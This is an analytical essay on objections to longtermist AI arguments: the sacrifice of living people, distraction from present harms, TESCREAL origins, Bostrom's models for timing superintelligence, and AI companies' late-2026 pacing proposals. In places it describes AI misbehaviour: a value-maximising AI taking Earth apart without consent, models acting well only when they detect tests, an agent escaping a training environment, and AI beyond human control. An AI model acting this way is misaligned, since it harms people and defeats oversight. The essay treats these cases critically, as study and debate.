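A donor who passes over people in need for the sake of other galaxies is gambling, and critics of the galaxies-at-risk framing think the donor may also be wronging someone. Some say the framing makes living people expendable. Others say it draws attention away from harm AI already does, that it came from eugenicists and serves billionaires, or that a clever person can use it to excuse anything. These complaints need separate answers because evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

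### Could an aligned AI sacrifice us?

Suppose people build a superintelligence that faithfully pursues any goal they give it, and they tell it to create as much value as it can with all the energy within reach. It must choose whether to use its first resources to keep people on Earth alive or to expand. On Bostrom's figure of 10²⁹ lives lost per second of delay, waiting less than 10⁻¹⁹ seconds would lose as many lives as there are people on Earth. On his cautious figure, the same loss would take less than a thousandth of a second. If taking the Earth apart would let the machine launch its probes an hour sooner, its instructions would require it to do so. It could not first ask people whether they wanted to move into computers, because waiting for their answers would take too long.

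The astronomical sacrifice dilemma arises when securing a vast future population could mean sacrificing people alive today. Most longtermist causes avoid it, because future people will exist only if present people survive. But a superintelligence might not need present people to create future ones, since it could raise new humans from stored embryos or run digital minds.

If it is right to sacrifice people alive today for a larger future, the future people for whom we died might be no safer than we were, because the settlers of the first thousand stars would also stand in the way of something larger. The reasoning isn't quite self-defeating, though, because a civilisation that followed it could still enjoy some of its futures. The reachable universe is finite, so the sacrifices would have to end, and there could be long good periods between them.

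A better answer is that people have rights. Greaves and MacAskill claim a duty to help the far future only where doing so violates no serious moral constraint, and killing eight billion people would surely violate one. A strict total utilitarian accepts such constraints only as useful rules. According to Globaia's digest of their evidence, Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru quote Bostrom's remark that, from this perspective, a "giant massacre for man" might be a "small misstep for mankind". Bostrom was comparing the sizes of disasters rather than recommending a massacre, but a machine that maximised value would act on that comparison.

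Moral uncertainty may protect people too, depending on how the machine handles it. If it weighs each moral view by its probability, the view that assigns the largest values wins, and people alive today are still in danger. If it imagines a parliament of moral views, the delegates who care about living people can bargain for the Earth to be spared. Even if sparing it delayed the launch by ten years, the delegates for the total view would lose so little that they should agree in return for almost any concession.

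Longtermists also set limits for themselves. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan describes how they talk of "getting off the crazy train", which means they stop following an argument before it reaches a monstrous conclusion. Human reason is fallible, so anyone who concludes that a genocide would prevent extinction is far more likely to be wrong than right. Brennan admits that hardly anyone can give a principled account of where they stop. Fallibility is a good reason for people to hold back, but a superintelligence might have much less cause to doubt its own calculations, so whoever chooses its goals would need to include the limit among them.

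Yudkowsky's proposed treaty against advanced AI is probably the closest anyone in this debate now comes to proposing a sacrifice. It would permit military strikes on countries that broke it, including nuclear powers. Torres criticises him for risking nuclear war. Brennan replies that Torres also wants a moratorium on AI research, which would be hard to enforce without some threat of force. If Yudkowsky is wrong that AI would otherwise kill everyone, the strikes would needlessly endanger millions of people, but because he had misjudged AI, not because he had overvalued distant stars.

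Neglect is a more realistic worry than killing. Gebru and Torres charge, Time reports, that these ideas lead people to tolerate poverty and rampant inequality if that makes a good outcome from AI slightly more likely. Brennan answers that large funders such as Open Philanthropy spread their money between present and future people because the best opportunities in any one area run out, just as an apple picker does better to take the low fruit from many trees than to strip one.

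This fairly describes what the funders do, but the galaxy calculation doesn't explain why they do it. Even on Greaves and MacAskill's smallest estimate of the future's size, opportunities in AI safety would have to become 4,000 times worse before malaria nets matched them. Funders who still buy nets are presumably moved by moral uncertainty, doubts about the estimates, or ordinary compassion.

### Does fear of extinction crowd out other concerns?

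A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about AI doomsday when AI was already causing problems. *Big bang, low bar* quotes its conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". The worry is that people who read about extinction will care less about biased hiring software, deepfake pornography, misinformation and lost jobs.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, most in the United States and the rest in Britain. They randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups read five news headlines with short opening texts, one about existential risks from AI, one about its immediate harms and one about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes,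 how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed people's ratings of the immediate harms, compared with reading nothing. The last column gives the probability of a change at least that large if the headlines had no effect, after a correction for the number of comparisons.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted probability |
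|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI could cause them | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Under 0.01 |
| AI could cause them | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI could cause them | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| They are likely | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| They are likely | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| They would matter | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| They would matter | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven ratings fell. The critics predict such a fall, and its p-value was very close to the usual threshold of 0.05, but it did not recur in the larger third experiment a few weeks later. The headlines did make people about a quarter of a point more inclined, on the five-point scale, to think that AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Even so, participants in the third experiment thought the immediate harms were more likely than the existential ones and would matter about as much.

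This is good evidence that a few frightening headlines don't make the public forget about present harms. It doesn't show what years of such coverage would do, and critics are often more worried about its effect on people with money and power. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) describes the complaint that talk of extinction distracts regulators, academics and funders, and notes that people who work on extinction risk dispute that attention is imbalanced in this way. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Gebru says researchers could once ignore these ideas, but the people who hold them now dominate funding and are "actually preventing me from doing my job". This is one person's experience, though she works in the field.

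A minister can't spend the same hour on two problems, so some competition for attention is inevitable. But Bristow and colleagues point out that the two camps also support many of the same policies. An inspector authorized to test models before release, for example, could check for both racial bias and dangerous abilities.

The science journalist Adam Becker argues in his book *More Everything Forever* (2025) that hope may distract people more than fear does. According to Science News' *Tech billionaires’ vision of an AI-dominated future is flawed — and dangerous*, he argues that visions of a limitless future in space divert attention from global warming, inequality and the danger of nuclear war. He gives two examples in an interview with Hendrix (2025), *Adam Becker Takes Aim at Silicon Valley Nonsense*. Sam Altman suggested building a superintelligent AI and asking it how to deal with climate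 change. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, said we would miss our climate goals anyway, so we should use even more energy to get to such an AI quickly.

Becker thinks climate change is a problem of political persuasion that more intelligence won't solve. He probably overstates this, since he accepts that some technology is missing, and cheap clean energy would make the persuading easier. But a government that delayed cutting emissions because a superintelligence might soon solve the problem would be risking the lives of people who never agreed to that risk. Hoes and Gilardi's test of distraction doesn't address this kind of delay, because it concerned headlines about existential risk.

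### Eugenicists and billionaires

In a 2024 paper in the journal First Monday, Gebru and Torres grouped seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL, which stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Rationalism here means a community around Yudkowsky that tries to reason better, and effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence to do as much good as possible. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, states their thesis that the values behind much of the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) come from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. AGI usually means AI that can do nearly everything people can.

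They point out that Julian Huxley, who popularised transhumanism, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks included "dysgenic pressures", the fear that less intelligent people will have more children than intelligent ones. In 1996, leading members of the Extropian mailing list ranked races by intelligence. Globaia's digest also mentions a score that the Centre for Effective Altruism tested for judging people's potential value. A former member of the movement said it deducted points from anyone with an ordinary IQ of 100. It gave low values to people working on poverty or climate change and the highest to people working on AI.

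The evidence about funders is easier to confirm. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) lists Elon Musk, Peter Thiel, Sam Altman, Marc Andreessen and Vitalik Buterin among the wealthy people whom Gebru and Torres connect with the bundle. They and a few others have put tens of billions of dollars into it.

Brennan accepts that the acronym helps outsiders notice assumptions that many people in Silicon Valley share, such as the idea that intelligence from Earth should spread across the stars, but objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven views as if they held all seven. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, while Andreessen thinks that anyone who delays it is responsible for the resulting deaths. Gebru and Torres do acknowledge that not everyone who wants to build AGI subscribes to these ideologies.

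The larger objection is that pointing to an argument's origins doesn't refute it. Bostrom's case for the galaxies has six premises, and race and IQ appear in none of them. On the total view, a given amount of happiness counts the same whoever has it. Eugenics is also less closely tied to the case for the galaxies than to transhumanism in general, because Huxley, the clearest link to organised eugenics, took little interest in space.

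The history still gives us a reason to watch for hidden rankings. When someone says that the galaxies should go to superior minds, we can fairly ask what those minds are superior at and who decided that. Tsiolkovsky's plan to replace "imperfect" creatures shows how easily a wish to fill space with good lives can become a judgement about who should be replaced.

Gebru and Torres make two better arguments, which are worth taking seriously whatever the framing's intellectual ancestry. Engineers can test a system that has a defined purpose, but nobody can design adequate tests for a machine that is supposed to do everything. A company that says it is protecting humanity from such a machine can also avoid answering for the harm its products do now.

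In *Astrotopia* (2022), the scholar of religion Mary-Jane Rubenstein compares today's plans to mine and settle space with the Christian ideas that European colonists used to justify taking other people's land. The comparison is weak if nobody lives on the worlds being settled. It is more convincing about the people left on Earth, since a few companies could again take the wealth and call it progress for humanity.

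Becker concentrates on motives. He told Hendrix that belief in an interstellar paradise gives technology leaders "moral absolution" and convinces them that what makes them rich is also good for everyone. He also points out that growth can't continue forever. If energy use rose by 3% a year, people would need the sun's whole output in a little over a thousand years. At the same rate, all 4 × 10²⁰ stars in the cosmic endowment would last them about another 1,600 years, even with instant travel. This is a good reason not to want the galaxies for the sake of endless growth, but it doesn't undermine Bostrom's argument, which depends on there being a large number of good lives, not on that number continuing to rise.

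Ćirković (2026), who earlier defended space settlement against Torres, replies angrily to Becker in *The penalty of Adams* and accuses him of contradicting himself. Ćirković argues that if superintelligence is a fantasy, nobody needs heavy regulation to prevent it, and that if people will never leave the Earth, settling space can't drain resources from better causes. Neither is a real contradiction, because companies can do plenty of damage while trying and failing to build a superintelligence, and a hopeless project can still waste a great deal of money.

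Ćirković's argument about patrons is stronger. Becker writes of Silicon Valley's leaders and their "kept futurists", but Ćirković points out that Becker accepted a grant from a billionaire's foundation for his own work. Having rich donors doesn't make longtermism false, any more than the grant makes Becker's book false. Ćirković also argues that any future, including one Becker would like, requires people to avoid extinction first. This is a strong defence of studying existential risk, but it gives no reason to settle other galaxies.

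### Finding a reason for what you already wanted

Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum and appears on Gebru and Torres's list of patrons, worries that some styles of thinking are easy to abuse. In a November 2025 essay, he uses "galaxy brain resistance" to mean how hard it is to misuse a style of thinking to argue for something you had already decided on for other reasons. He compares this with falsifiability in science. A way of arguing that can support any conclusion gives no real support to the one you draw.

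Arguments from the fate of the galaxies do rather badly by this test. Prisco appeals to our cosmic destiny to support developing AI quickly. Yudkowsky and Soares fear for the same galaxies and want to stop developing it. Torres, who fears wars in space, wants people to stay on Earth.

The head of an AI company might reason that having a careful company in the lead reduces existential risk by one in a million. With 10³⁵ lives at stake, that reduction would outweigh any number of broken promises or mistreated workers. Nobody could check that estimate, and the head of a rival company could make the same argument.

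However, the argument supports fewer conclusions than this suggests. Nobody who accepts Bostrom's premises about delay and risk can defend a dangerous rush on the grounds that delay wastes starlight. The argument is loose mostly because people have to guess how much one person's actions change the risk. People also abuse arguments from national security and economic growth, yet countries still have enemies and poor people still need money. Similarly, the claim that the galaxies matter isn't false just because someone benefits from it.

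Buterin's worry justifies more suspicion of the calculation when it supports a choice that would make someone rich or powerful anyway than when it supports resigning. Firm rules, such as not lying to the public, also help because people can follow them without estimating anything about other galaxies. People can also check whether the conclusion still holds when they leave the galaxies out.

### Eight billion people may be enough

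The case for preventing an AI catastrophe holds up fairly well even if we count only people alive today. Greaves and MacAskill assume that a billion dollars would prevent 1% of this century's AI catastrophes, and we can suppose that such a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people now alive.

| Chance of catastrophe without the spending | Living people saved, in expectation | Cost per life |
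|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 80,000 | $12,500 |
| 1% | 800,000 | $1,250 |
| 5% | 4 million | $250 |
| 10% | 8 million | $125 |

Malaria nets save a life for about $4,000, so AI safety is the better choice if the chance of catastrophe is above roughly 0.3%. At 5%, the median in the survey Greaves and MacAskill cite, AI safety is sixteen times as cost-effective as the nets. These figures somewhat overstate the case for AI safety, because many people now alive will have died of other causes before a catastrophe late in the century. The 1% is also a guess. If the true figure were a hundredth of that, the nets would be the better choice in every row.

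The disagreement is then mostly about facts. Brennan, discussing Torres, argues that whether someone worries more about AI or climate change depends on whether they think AI might kill everyone within thirty years, not on what they think of longtermism. Bristow and colleagues report a similar argument, that preventing an AI catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else the people who advocate it believe. Protecting living people also answers much of the complaint about sacrifice, because they benefit.

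Leaving out the galaxies does change what people should do. If only living people count, a disaster that killed 99% of them would be almost as bad as one that killed everybody. For a longtermist, the last 1% could matter more than all the rest, because the survivors might rebuild. Refuges and seed stores would therefore be much more valuable to a longtermist. If only living people count, a catastrophe in 200 years would count for nothing, although most people would want to prevent it if they could. Living people might also gain a great deal from AI, such as cures for their diseases, and those gains have to be weighed against the danger.

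If we count only the eight billion people alive today, the largest omission is what a superintelligence would do elsewhere. An AI might leave the Earth in peace, cure every illness on it and fill the other galaxies with minds in constant pain. On this view, we would have no reason to object.

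## What each moral view implies for the pace of AI

Delaying superintelligence by a year would mean losing lives, distant galaxies or very little, depending on whose interests count morally. The delay might also make superintelligence safer. We can therefore compare moral views by how much safer it would have to make superintelligence to be worthwhile under each view.

### If every future life counts

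On the total view, a year's delay loses one part in 5 billion of what the galaxies could hold, and Ord points out that an equal gain elsewhere would offset the loss. The extra year might raise the chance of success by that much, or improve what people eventually do in each galaxy by that much. Someone who holds the total view should therefore accept a very long delay for almost any real gain in safety.

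That doesn't mean they should want one. Suppose that superintelligence built today would have a 20% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of research removes a tenth of the remaining risk. Waiting also exposes civilisation to other dangers, such as engineered pandemics. If these have a chance *h* of destroying it in any year, the chance of surviving a wait of *t* years and then building superintelligence safely is about

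e^(−ht) × (1 − 0.2 × 0.9ᵗ)

If the other dangers amount to 0.1% a century, this chance is highest after about 73 years, when the risk from superintelligence has fallen to about one in 10,000. If they amount to 10% a century, the best wait is about 29 years. Too few galaxies are lost in the meantime to affect either figure, so the figures are much the same for someone who thinks value has a ceiling. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) cites a similar model by Binder, in which people should stop waiting once the gain in safety no longer exceeds the danger of waiting.

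On the total view, a pause would lose a great deal of value if it never ended. Bostrom worries that a brief moratorium might become a permanent ban. If a ten-year pause had a 1% chance of becoming permanent, and nobody could settle the galaxies without superintelligence, the expected loss would equal that of about 50 million years of ordinary delay. The pause would then have to reduce the risk of catastrophe by roughly one percentage point to be worthwhile.

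### If only living people count

Bostrom also considered person-affecting views in his 2003 paper on astronomical waste. If nobody alive today will live to enjoy the galaxies, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each living person. He regarded this as a disaster roughly on the scale of world poverty and disease, so preventing it would be very important but would not outweigh everything else.

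Speed matters much more if some living people could survive until the expansion. Bostrom thought it unreasonable to put the chance of a Singularity or a cure for ageing within our lifetimes below about 1%. People who lived to see the expansion might use its resources to enlarge their minds and live for billions of subjective years. He admitted that extra wealth does little for someone as rich as Bill Gates, but doubted that the same must be true of extra life and mental power. If it isn't, even a 1% chance of so much life is worth an enormous amount to each person. Anyone who dies of old age first would miss it, as would anyone killed in a catastrophe. People who care only about the living must therefore balance speed against safety, whereas on the total view safety always comes first.

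In a 2026 paper, Bostrom makes a case for speed that doesn't depend on the galaxies. He leaves out aliens, digital minds and future generations, and asks what would give people alive today the longest and best lives. About 170,000 people die every day. Yudkowsky and Soares say that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies, and Bostrom answers that everyone also dies if nobody builds it. He compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal illness rather than to Russian roulette.

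In his simplest model, the average person has about 40 years left. If AI ended ageing, everyone might keep the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, which is about 0.07% a year. Dividing 1 by 0.0007 gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If superintelligence has a chance *x* of killing everyone immediately, building it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97%. At 97%, each person has a 3% chance of living 1,400 more years, or 42 years on average.

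This result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. The model also includes only two options, building superintelligence now or never building it.

### How long the living should wait

Bostrom's next model allows people to wait while research reduces the risk. But about 2.5% of people die in each year of waiting and miss the chance of a much longer life. If the risk is 20%, another year of waiting is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by about 1.9 percentage points. On the total view, roughly a hundred-millionth of that reduction would be enough to make up for the galaxies lost in a year.

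The best wait is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p is the risk today, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after superintelligence, 1/40 and 1/1,400. If research removes a fraction g of the remaining risk each year, r is −ln(1 − g). Where the formula gives a negative number, people should not wait at all. The table shows some results.

| Risk if built today | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
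|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | No wait | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | No wait | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | No wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

A long wait makes sense only if the risk is high and research reduces it at a moderate pace. If research is very slow, waiting achieves little, and if it is very fast, a short wait is enough. The hardest result to accept is probably that people should build superintelligence at once when it has a 50% chance of killing everyone and that risk falls by 1% a year.

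Bostrom adds three refinements. People may care less about benefits that come later, so he discounts future years by 3% a year. Life after superintelligence might be better as well as longer, so he assumes it is twice as good. Finally, hardly anyone would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, so he borrows a formula from health economics in which the value of x years is proportional to x^0.74. Under this formula, ten times as many years are worth only about 5.5 times as much. The table adds these refinements one at a time, for a risk that falls by a tenth each year.

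| Model | Best wait at 20% risk | Best wait at 50% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| With 3% discounting | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| And life afterwards twice as good | No wait | 6.7 years |
| And extra years worth less and less | 1 year | 8.4 years |

None of these changes turns a short wait into a very long one. However, nobody has ever had to choose between lifespans of many centuries, so the figure of 0.74 may be far too high for lifespans that long. Bostrom accepts that the view that a life is more or less complete at about seventy would justify a significantly longer wait, but he thinks people hold it mainly because old age is now so often painful and lonely.

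The best time also differs from person to person. On the simple model, if the risk falls by a tenth each year, someone who expects to live eight more years should want superintelligence immediately at any risk below 54%. Someone who expects 60 more years should wait about four years even at a 20% risk. Bostrom thinks that giving priority to the worst-off would generally favour an earlier date, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and often less time to wait.

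### Moving fast, then pausing

Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after someone develops a system that could become superintelligent, but before they fully deploy it. Researchers could then study the real system and use it to help with the research. He imagines very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then diminishing returns.

Suppose the first year of such a pause cut the risk from 20% to 10%, and the second year cut it from 10% to 9%. The first year would be well worth it, but the second would not, because at a 10% risk, a year's wait is worthwhile only if it removes at least about 2.2 percentage points. Bostrom sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many of his scenarios, people should even speed up the early stages to reach the point where a pause does the most good.

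He also considers safety tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its true risk. People should then follow a rule rather than fix a date, deploying the system sooner if it keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. Such tests can identify a terrible system, but they cannot reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. A system that behaved well only when it recognised a test would make the tests useless.

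Real pauses may go wrong in other ways. If people pause too early, they may be less willing to pause again when it would help. A government moratorium might push the work into military projects, and a treaty might push it into secret ones. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, causing a sudden and dangerous leap afterwards. Bostrom finds it more attractive for the leading developer to use up its lead by taking extra precautions, but notes that any lead now amounts to a few months at most. He concludes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

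Someone who holds the total view could agree with Bostrom about the pause before deployment. They would have much less reason to hurry to reach that pause, because his main reason for hurrying is that living people will die in the meantime.

### Objections to Bostrom's model

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, counts Bostrom among the people who have most influenced his thinking about AI, but finds the case for acceleration "abhorrent". He objects that the model leaves out future generations, although many living people care about them, and that it measures people's well-being rather than what they want. He doubts that an average person would accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000.

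Bostrom thinks people's concern for each other roughly cancels out, since a grandmother may want a later date for her grandchildren's sake while they may want an earlier one for hers. This argument covers only people who are already alive. A critic in an online forum suggested supposing that people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for the sake of all later generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, they should then wait nearly 11 years instead of 8 months, and the risk when they went ahead would be about 6% instead of 19%. In this case, a fairly modest concern for posterity makes more difference than any of Bostrom's refinements.

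Other forum critics objected that the model leaves out fates worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI. They also thought it gave too little weight to the chance that medicine will lengthen lives without superintelligence. Bostrom replied that progress against ageing has so far been slow. He agrees that a breakthrough could justify a much longer wait, and one version of the model assumes that death rates fall sharply before deployment.

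One objection to adding up years of life is that it can treat people alive today as expendable, even when the calculation leaves out galaxies and future generations. Bostrom notes that the risk in his model can also stand for the share of people who die. In the simplest model, building superintelligence would then be worthwhile even if it were certain to kill 97% of people, as long as the other 3% lived for 1,400 years. The average would rise from 40 years to 42, but nearly everyone would consider this monstrous.

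In the forum, Bostrom answered that he does not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He suggested that it might be one component of a more plausible view, or one group in a moral parliament, so its implications are worth working out. In earlier papers he had worked out the implications of the opposite view, which he considers even further from how governments decide.

Häggström expected this defence and calls it a motte-and-bailey, which means making a bold claim, then retreating to a modest one when criticized. His criticism is partly fair. The paper states its limits clearly, but its comparison with surgery sounds like a verdict on what humanity should do, and people will probably repeat the comparison without the limits.

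### If suffering or consent comes first

For someone who mainly fears suffering, delaying AI does harm because disease and factory farming continue in the meantime. But settled galaxies could contain vastly more suffering than Earth does, so even a tiny reduction in the chance of that would justify waiting a year.

Ordinary safety research might not reduce that chance. An AI with no interest in minds might fill the galaxies with machinery, while an AI that almost shared human values might fill them with minds that it treats badly. An AI that perfectly obeyed a cruel owner could be worse than either. Delay would be most valuable if people used it to agree on safeguards like those Tomasik wants, such as a ban on simulations that contain suffering. It would be much less valuable if they used it only to make AI more obedient.

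People who put rights first can object to the comparison with surgery. A surgeon needs the patient's consent, however good the odds, and anyone who built superintelligence would be operating on eight billion people. Häggström complains that Bostrom does not mention consent. He accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

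Relying on majority consent is a compromise, since a majority can't normally give up other people's right not to be killed. A less strict view would allow people to impose very small risks without asking, as airlines do on everyone who lives under a flight path. Superintelligence would have to pose a similarly small risk before anyone built it. Both views are hard on people who are dying of diseases that a superintelligence might cure. Defenders can reply that failing to rescue someone is usually less wrong than killing someone else, so the sick have no right to a cure that endangers everyone.

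The table compares the views for a risk that starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year.

| View | Main cost of waiting a year | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| Total view | One part in 5 billion of the galaxies, and exposure to other dangers | About 73 years, if other dangers are 0.1% a century |
| Value has a ceiling | Exposure to other dangers | About the same |
| Only living people count, and AI ends ageing | 2.5% of them die and miss about 1,400 years | 8 months |
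| Only living people count, and AI adds 20 years | 2.5% of them die and miss about 60 years | About 11 years |
| Suffering comes first | Suffering that AI could have relieved | Until vast suffering is unlikely enough |
| Rights come first | Deaths that AI could have prevented | Until most people consent, or the risk is small enough to impose |

The total view and the person-affecting view conflict severely if AI can end ageing. On Bostrom's figures, only about one in six people now alive would survive a 73-year wait.

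### The limits that AI companies proposed in late 2026

In the autumn of 2026, leaders of the largest AI companies began to call for limits on their own pace. In September, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, urged "extreme caution", warning that AI was becoming harder for people to understand and control and would soon be able to improve itself without them (Insurance Journal, *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI*, 2026).

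The same month, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should slow down so that work on preventing risks can keep up. He wants this even though he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Of all the companies' arguments, this is the closest to Bostrom's model, since it concerns the health of living people and a risk that falls with time.

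In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because developers' choices change the chance. It proposes legislation that includes a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) agrees that carelessness would make the risks worse, but objects that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that good choices can make them very small. If Mowshowitz is right to doubt this claim, safety research may progress much more slowly than Amodei hopes, and in Bostrom's model the best length of time to wait depends strongly on the speed of that progress.

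On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed that companies agree on how far AI may exceed human abilities. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, but a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before crossing each limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI had suspended work on its strongest models in September, after an agent broke out of a closed training environment. OpenAI wants shared rules so that careful developers don't fall behind.

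OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* gives human empowerment as the reason both to build AI and to limit it. Its proposed limits would apply even to an AI that works as intended. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes OpenAI's warning that even a well-aligned AI "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

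Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded for Anthropic on 4 December. He writes that because people are still uncertain about alignment, "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight." Much of his article is about how to measure progress. Pachocki had suggested basing limits partly on how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan welcomes the idea but notes that this measure doesn't reflect later training, which teaches models skills such as writing code.

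None of these reasons mentions galaxies. That is only weak evidence about what the companies' leaders believe, since *AI 2040* left galaxies out of its main text to avoid putting off policymakers. But the leaders' public reasons don't depend on galaxies mattering morally. For example, Kaplan's concern about oversight makes sense on almost any moral view, because an AI that nobody can correct might kill people, waste the galaxies or cause enormous suffering.

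Altman and Brockman go further, writing that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control of the future. This pledge makes more sense as a claim about people's right to govern themselves, because it doesn't follow from the total view or from Bostrom's model. Someone who only added up well-being would accept a perfectly aligned AI that used the galaxies well and let everyone live for 1,400 years, even if nobody could control it. It is hard to tell how much delay Altman and Brockman would accept in practice, because they don't say where the first limit should be, who would enforce it, or what should happen to a company that crossed it.
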